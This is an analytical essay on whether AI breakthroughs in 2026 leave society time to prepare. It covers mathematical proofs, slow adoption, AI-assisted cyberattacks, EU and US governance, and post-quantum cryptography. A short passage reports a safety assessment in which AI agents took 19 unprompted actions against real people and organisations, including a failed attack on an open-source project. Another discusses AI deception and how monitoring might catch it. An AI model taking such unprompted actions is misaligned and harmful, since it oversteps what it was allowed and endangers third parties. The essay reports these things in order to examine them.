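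Axiom's 24-day project replaced even more human labour. The original classification fills roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from it as substantial. The project also yielded a new result in group theory. Axiom had been preparing for longer than 24 days. Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company was founded in March 2025, about 19 months before the announcement, and that it trains its own mathematical models.

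The agents in both of these projects had a published proof to follow, but none existed for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, so it is the best of the three cases for the claim that breakthroughs take days. Physical Superintelligence's system found a proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, so this time a result was both found and understood quickly. However, the startup was running a non-public model that Anthropic had already spent a lot of time and money building.

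Even the most famous result did not arrive within days. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks, with a specialist involved throughout. That is very fast for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

### What came before the run

Elapsed time also doesn't show how much work was done, because many agents can work at once. OpenAI says the group that solved Navier–Stokes had on the order of 10,000 agents working simultaneously. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of agent work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. A laboratory that can't afford thousands of agents would take longer to find the same answer, if it found it at all.

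People had already done much of the groundwork. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already nearing a solution with the help of AI tools, and a rumour about their work prompted OpenAI to start working on the problem. OpenAI denies using their work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

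OpenAI also proved in September that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. AI can evidently do the work of those missing researchers. Witten sees no similar techniques to build on for the other half of that prize problem, known as the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is far off.

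It is hard to say how long the systems took to build. OpenAI began training its model on 28 August, eight days before the model solved Navier–Stokes, but that training relied on years of earlier research and investment in computing power. A laboratory starting from nothing in late August could not have had the same model by September.

The time the ability took to develop once it was visible matters more to people trying to prepare. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. OpenAI published ten more research results in August, and Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in September. The public therefore had about eight months of warning, which is much longer than 88 hours but very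 short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

### Results released together, and failures nobody reports

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when companies' models find results. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, reproduces OpenAI's chronology for Yang–Mills. The model produced its proof on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The company finished formalising the proof on 16 October and announced it on the 26th. The two announcements were seven weeks apart, although OpenAI obtained the results within a few days of each other.

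The October release is misleading in the opposite direction. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all published on the same day. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released them on the recommendation of an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians. The date therefore reflects a decision about publishing, and dividing 372 by one day would not measure the rate of discovery.

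A sudden burst of results can also come from a backlog of solvable problems. After OpenAI's ten August results, people found that older public models could solve at least some of the same problems once somebody asked. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, took this as a sign that such a backlog had built up. A new model can clear a backlog very quickly, but only once. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are also limited, since mathematicians used to come up with new ones while struggling with the old. But a backlog can't fully explain the advances, because the problems solved from September onwards were much harder than a contest problem.

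Failures are harder to count, because companies rarely publish them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release. If each of the 372 families is roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. The average of three hours' computing is for each solution found, so it can't be used to estimate how long the model would have needed for the other 91 percent. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the August batch that they had tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each. During the September effort, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes once it looked the most promising. More than half of the 300 billion tokens the agents produced were for other problems.

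Suppose a laboratory gives each of 100 famous problems a three-day run and solves ten. It can truthfully announce ten breakthroughs that took three days each, but someone who needed one particular problem solved had only a one in ten chance. Preparation is usually like that person's situation, because a safety method has to solve the problem at hand. The low success rate matters less for getting headlines or improving AI generally, where a laboratory can use whichever advances turn up.

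The runs are still impressive. A mathematician who solved 9 percent of 4,000 open problems would be extraordinary. But the typical time to solve a hard problem is unknown, because most of the attempts stopped without an answer.

### Why mathematics is unusually quick to check

Checking a major proof used to take nearly as much patience as writing it. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, and two months into the review, a colleague's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to close. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of volunteers compiled Alpöge's 17-million-line proof and ran it through several independent checkers. According to Not Boring, two Lean organisations certified the proof within 24 hours of its release.

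Lean itself can have bugs. In September the security company Trail of Bits found one that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) says the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have patched it. Bugs like this are a good reason to use more than one checker, as Anthropic did for its own Fermat proof.

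A person also has to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, which is far easier than following the proof. The five outside physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the formal statement, but added that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

Rapid checking helps AI find proofs as well as confirm them. Anthropic says Claude appears to test its ideas with partly finished Lean proofs. Few other fields have such fast checks. Defector argues that theoretical computer science was next to fall to AI because it too is purely deductive, while physics ultimately depends on experiments. Medicine has to wait for trials on patients. Even in mathematics, it can take a long time to judge whether a new concept is good. The wait can last a century, according to a section heading in *Grant Sanderson*,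 Patel's interview with the mathematics educator.

A proof may also change little outside mathematics. The October release lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, from about 2.37 to 2.25. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody had yet found a case in which the new method was faster in practice, so it had not been shown to speed up AI systems, even though they spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices. In cryptography, however, a proof can matter at once, and Anthropic's November results on lattice systems included a new attack.

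AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how quickly results can be checked. A small training experiment can produce a clear score in hours, but finding out whether a model behaves well over months of real use takes months. The speed of the mathematical results is therefore better evidence about the parts of AI development that have quick, automatic tests than about the safety questions that don't.

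### The people who have to read it all

Lean helps mathematicians confirm that a proof is correct more than it helps them understand it. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

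The rewriting is harder than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showing that the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Someone reading the paper may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

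The Riemann proof came with no readable paper. Volunteers soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and one aggressively shortened version has 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. About two weeks after the announcement, leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof, according to Defector. AI can presumably help people understand proofs too, and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof shows that people can absorb some results within weeks. The time needed seems to depend heavily on how long the argument is and whether anyone has tried to explain it.

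The strain also shows in the number of papers. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science usually post their work on arXiv, a free server, before a journal reviews it. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the server's operators announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, which they called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, about 4 percent more than in September.

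The cap is good evidence that human review has become the slower step, because the server introduced it when its moderators couldn't keep up. If anything, it understates the problem, because moderators only screen papers for suitability, and properly reviewing a difficult proof takes far longer. But the submission figures cover many fields and don't separate AI's work from people's, so they can't show how much of the growth consists of real advances.

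The time mathematicians take to understand new results doesn't necessarily slow the laboratories down. OpenAI released its October results while mathematicians were still working through the September one, and Anthropic quotes Buzzard as saying that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on. An AI system can use a checked theorem that no human understands. In September OpenAI set up a group of mathematicians to help it review and share new results, but told them they would not advise on how fast its own work in mathematics should go.

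## Whether slow adoption gives society more time

Mathematicians needed weeks to start making sense of proofs that AI systems had found in days, and hospitals and courts have far more to rearrange than mathematicians do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they think such delays matter more than the speed of AI research. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, over decades, with people and institutions deciding how.

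### Why a better model changes little by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, customs and laws to change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with programming, where language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals began making simple apps for themselves.

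Different obstacles slow each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took them over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Developers face a milder version of the same difficulty in offices. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so they may have to learn how to make AI useful separately in each sector, or even in each firm.

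Institutions can take the longest to change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole building around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly, but they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test with benchmarks or proofs, so the evidence has to come from how people use AI.

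### What people do with the AI they have

Generative AI spread quickly, but most people used it rarely. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used it, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent in three years. Yet it took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. ChatGPT took about two months to gain its first 100 million users and roughly a year to gain the next 100 million. Almost a year after its reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

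These figures are too old to show how much people use AI at the end of 2026. But they show why a count of users can exaggerate the change, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month still counts as a user. Revenue can exaggerate it too, since a firm can pay for licences its staff seldom use.

Programming is a tougher test of the thesis because programmers have adopted AI exceptionally fast and few regulations restrict its use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If better models led directly to mass layoffs, software companies should have been among the first to make them.

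Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that there is already enough evidence to reject that story. They describe software development, like many kinds of office work, as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up the middle layer, but people still have to decide what to make and make sure it reaches whoever needs it. They say better models alone won't be enough to automate the outer layers.

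Part of the evidence comes from New York, which in March 2025 added a checkbox about AI to the notices that employers file before mass layoffs, as Willison notes in a summary of the essay. Employers may have reasons not to tick it, and six months is a short time to judge agents that only began to work in December. The lack of mass layoffs by June 2026 is decent evidence that employers don't replace people as soon as a model is good enough, but much weaker evidence for the "won't" in the essay's title.

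AI has spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals had good reason to be wary of anything more complex. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical records company, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

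Doctors use AI, but often for mundane work such as transcribing dictated notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent said in 2024 that they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

Utah is letting AI into medicine in stages. The state already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a pilot that began on 5 October lets AI from another company, Nolla Health, issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

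Utah sets the length of these stages by number of patients, so a popular service could pass through them quickly. The stages are also more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a harmful error with one patient in a thousand, there is only about a 39 percent chance that it will make one in the first 500 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but for riskier drugs the state would need longer stages, which would slow the release further.

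### Measuring the adaptation buffer

Criminals can adopt AI quickly even if hospitals adopt it slowly. For misuse, the delay that matters is Toner's adaptation buffer, which ends once a capability is cheap and widespread. Her argument rests on the difference between the most advanced models and a fixed level of capability, either of which a government might try to control. The most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, which are hard to hide. A fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, may also need such a cluster at first, but it keeps getting cheaper. Toner wrote that often only a couple of years pass before a high-end gaming chip can do the same thing.

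She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up having to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real controls on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, those controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

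Toner therefore wants governments to use the delay to make society less vulnerable, for example by retraining the people who run critical infrastructure or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly aims to reduce the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

To measure a buffer, researchers would first have to choose a specific capability, such as breaking into a standard test network without human help in half of all attempts. They would then record when the first closed model managed it and when an open model, one that anybody can download and run, managed it for less than some set cost. The time between the two dates is the whole buffer. Defenders can use only the part that remains once they know what to prepare for:

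usable buffer = date of cheap, wide availability − date when defenders learn of the capability

Suppose a company's unreleased model gains the ability in January, the company announces this in April, and an open model that runs on a gaming computer can do the same the following January. The buffer is twelve months, but defenders have only nine of them to prepare because they don't learn of the ability until April. A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its old systems has a margin of minus nine months.

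Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by warning defenders before the capability arrives. She thought defenders had already received such a warning about biological weapons, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Faster progress can shrink the buffer even if the capability gap between open models and the frontier stays the same. Suppose open models stay 10 points below the frontier on a capability index while the frontier rises 20 points a year. They reach each level six months after the frontier did. If both double their pace and stay 10 points apart, the delay falls to three months. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best public ones, which leaves little time for any preparation that has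 to go through procurement.

Comparing models by their general scores can also make the buffer look shorter or longer than it is. An open model may match a closed one on public tests and still be worse at a long, messy break-in, so the buffer looks too short. But Toner worried that somebody might invent a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which could end the buffer without a new model. An attacker who buys illicit access to a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one.

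### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Attackers now have both kinds of shortcut. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attackers combined cheap open models, or access from illegal resellers, with tools meant for penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weak points. Some attacks knocked out services, and others broke into systems.

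The weaknesses they exploited were mostly basic lapses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools often look for systems anyone can reach from the internet, then try lists of easily guessed passwords. The speed is new, and a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

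The agency's annual statistics end on 31 August, so they can't show how large the rise was. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* puts the number of attacks reported to the NCSC in the year to that date at 1,831, 80 of them nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

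Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) lists 163 reports of unauthorised access in May, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous financial year.

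It is unclear how much of this was caused by AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so 830 reports may come from far fewer attacks.

A separate survey by MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, found a much smaller increase in October. It counted 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September and a total of 485 by 13 October, according to *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026). Leaks in early October therefore came about 40 percent faster than the January to September average, not five times faster. The survey covers far fewer leaks, so it may have missed most of the surge. Both sources show that 2026 was much worse than 2025, but the October spike is less certain.

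The FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to automate attacks on US critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that officials suspect hackers linked to China of using Artex, a free AI penetration-testing tool, to break into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. China denies it.

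These attacks are the strongest evidence against relying on slow adoption. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe exist because errors have serious consequences, regulators intervene or an organisation has to change how it works. A hacker loses almost nothing by guessing a wrong password, and doesn't need a regulator's approval to guess again. In 2025 the two wrote that rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks could leave regulators too late to act. They said they had seen no examples of it, but crime now looks like one.

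Criminals can also be held up by the steps they have been slower to automate. Some hackers had automated their break-ins faster than their ransom collection. When one American company tried to give in to their demands, they asked it to wait patiently until they had capacity, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*.

The episode also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of remedies more than their view of speed. They had argued that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email filters and secure networks, because a model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write will be used for marketing or fraud. The NCSC's findings fit this argument well. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports the agency's advice that organisations make better use of existing tools and standards, which work against both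 AI-powered and conventional attacks.

But defenders adopt things slowly too. Many organisations still hadn't replaced default passwords, which they could have done without any advance warning about AI. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap". A longer adaptation buffer wouldn't have helped those organisations much, because they weren't using the time they had. Slow adoption can therefore either increase or reduce the time society has to prepare, depending on whether people are slow to adopt the dangerous technology or the defences against it.

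Defenders can move fast when they have to, but haste can cause problems. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, from Boston 25 News, reports that governments and companies worked on urgent updates in late October after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 percent of websites depend on. TechRadar blamed a series of November outages that affected banks and American air traffic control on organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI threats.

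### Risks that begin inside the laboratory

A company that uses its own models internally doesn't need to find customers or wait for a licence, and its staff are probably keener on new models than almost anyone else. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, and its estimate concerns this internal use. Harm can also start while developers are still testing a model. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a safety assessment in July in which AI agents took 19 unprompted actions involving real people or organisations, including a failed attack on an open-source software project.

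Narayanan and Kapoor say less about this because they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets them as saying that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It objects that an AI that became extremely good at coding might pick up general skills that let it advance quickly in other areas without much real-world feedback. A laboratory could then go through several generations of models while hospitals were still testing the first.

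They reply that laboratories have limits too. Computing power is expensive, and neural networks made slow progress for years partly because the hardware wasn't good enough. More research also doesn't always bring more new ideas. In a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more papers. A laboratory of automated researchers might refine existing methods very quickly and still miss the next major idea.

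Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies are unlikely to let AI developers scale those up at will. To do great harm, an AI would need access as well as ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant that access only after a system has proved reliable in less important work. They conclude that AI systems improving their own design wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are partly outside the technology.

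The limits on hardware and ideas are real, but they don't imply a particular timeline. A shortage of computing power that prevents research from going ten times as fast might still let it go twice as fast, which is enough to eliminate many margins of time. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months. The limit on access is weakest inside the laboratory, where a model that helps with research may already be working on the company's code and experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can handle with testing and monitoring, some of it by other AIs. If testing and monitoring fail, slow adoption elsewhere won't protect the company.

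In a footnote to their newsletter, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Toner also limits her own argument. She wrote that people have a lot of experience with new technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands, but none with machines smarter and more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adapting over time would work for such machines.

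## How long laws and technical protections take to put in place

An organisation can replace a default password in minutes, but a law on AI or new encryption for the whole internet takes years to put in place. Dated records show what takes up that time.

### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It would ban a few uses of AI and put heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. As Verfassungsblog points out, the proposal didn't define general-purpose AI and covered only systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators were still arguing about how to treat general-purpose models in the last weeks of talks, in December 2023.

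| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those rules | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
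| Duties for high-risk AI inside other products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

How long preparation takes therefore depends heavily on which step counts as being prepared. For general-purpose models, enforcement matters most. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. August 2026 was three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

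The last two dates in the table are postponements. Companies originally had to meet the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and the AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The law firm CMS attributes the extension to late technical standards and guidance, and to countries that were slow to set up the authorities meant to supervise companies. Without the extension, many companies would have had legal duties but no agreed way to meet them five years after the AI Act was proposed, and some countries would have had hardly anyone to check compliance.

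The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had predicted in *The closing window for AI governance* that the Act would be difficult to amend. The amendment took only eight months, but much of it gave businesses more time, and stricter rules might have met more resistance.

But National Law Review warns against reading the Omnibus as a general pause, and some of its provisions tighten the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, a bigger enforcement role. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That is little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package. Hardly anyone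 defends such systems, and companies don't need a new technical standard to know what is banned.

### The White House accord, in about three months

The United States took a much quicker route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control each company promised. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will see that the company fixes any problems.

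Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If everyone keeps to these dates, the teams and auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, and the standards will follow a month later. More than five years passed before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

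The companies could move this fast because they left out the parts that take legislators years to settle. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

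Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company can't reliably detect when its model breaks into other computers. The board committee has promised to make sure the company fixes the fault, but if it decides the repair can wait until after the next release, nobody outside the company can overrule it under the accord. A company that picks and pays its own auditor also has a reason to avoid a strict one. And because the deadline for auditors comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards, some auditors may start work before the standards are agreed. The accord's promises also don't cover developers that didn't sign it.

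Voluntary arrangements can also be hidden from the public. In June the administration set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders can't judge whether a review is strict if they don't know what it involves.

A quick promise can still be useful as a trial run for a law. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and legislators would learn from a year of real audits which checks catch anything. That would shorten the time needed to put a law in place, but the accord could equally delay one if companies argue that it makes a law unnecessary.

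### Replacing the internet's encryption

Technical protections can take longer to put in place than laws. A well-documented example is the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by large quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for new methods long before anyone could build such a computer.

NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* shows that the agency asked the world's cryptographers for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 of them a year later. NIST narrowed these to 26 in January 2019, then to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. It announced its first selections in July 2022 and published three finished standards on 13 August 2024, seven years and eight months after it asked for proposals.

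Cryptographers spent much of that time trying to break the candidates. Andrew Regenscheid, a NIST mathematician interviewed in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, says seven years of public analysis exposed weaknesses in some of them and gave people reason to trust the rest. A contributor to *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, an online discussion thread, thought the competition had gone on too long and NIST should have picked the most promising candidates. That would have saved years, but NIST might have chosen a scheme that was later broken. Rainbow was one of the seven finalists in 2020, and in 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke a version of it in a weekend on a laptop.

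AI is now helping with this work. HAWK, a later candidate for digital signatures, had been available for researchers to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. They could withdraw it that quickly because nobody depended on it yet.

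Replacing a cryptographic method that people already depend on is slow. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* estimates that full adoption can take 10 to 20 years after a standard is finished. Regenscheid expects the move to post-quantum cryptography to be the hardest such change so far, because nearly everything from laptops to credit cards contains cryptography and many of the steps have to happen in sequence. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Some hardware can't be updated at all after purchase. A government that issues passports with the new signatures gains little until passport readers can verify them.

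US agencies must change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and replace those systems' digital signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining federal systems have until 2035, the year by which Britain also advises organisations to finish. The whole effort will have taken more than 18 years, from NIST's call for proposals to the change in the last systems.

Parts of the switch to post-quantum encryption have gone much faster. Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports that it already protects 73 percent of the human traffic passing through Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. A few firms make the popular browsers and run the biggest networks, so they can change most connections with software updates. Everything else is slower to change, such as a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years.

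### Seventeen days to assess an attack

Two of NIST's three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on such problems, with results found by an internal Claude model. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially.

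An attack like this can be better in theory but slower on the problem sizes used in practice. In an invented example, an old attack needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, and a new one needs 2 to the power of 10(log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 4,096, the new attack takes 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps, far fewer than the old one's 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. But when *n* is 256, the new attack takes 2⁶⁴⁰ steps and the old one only 2²⁵⁶, so the new attack doesn't help if everyone uses problems that small.

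The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached much the same conclusion about the real attack on the day the papers came out. At the sizes used in the standards, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the panel's advice to continue the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer would be able to break the older systems still in use. The panel warned that improvements to the attack could change its assessment.

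The panel had a head start. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic had first shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November. On 3 December, 17 days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A computer could check the proofs, which presumably let the experts concentrate on what the results meant for real systems.

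If the verdict had been bad, people would have known within weeks that they needed to replace ML-KEM, but replacing it would have taken years. Cryptographers had partly prepared for this. NIST's third standard relies on a different kind of mathematics, and in March 2025 NIST chose another algorithm, HQC, to standardise. The review panel recommends combining two methods with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace one method without rebuilding everything else, which makes the next replacement faster.

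Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, concluded from the episode that there was plenty of time to continue the migration. But according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up at once, although a joint government statement that day described no immediate and widespread threat. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the warnings were prompted by unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Estimates of the remaining time based only on published papers may therefore be too optimistic.

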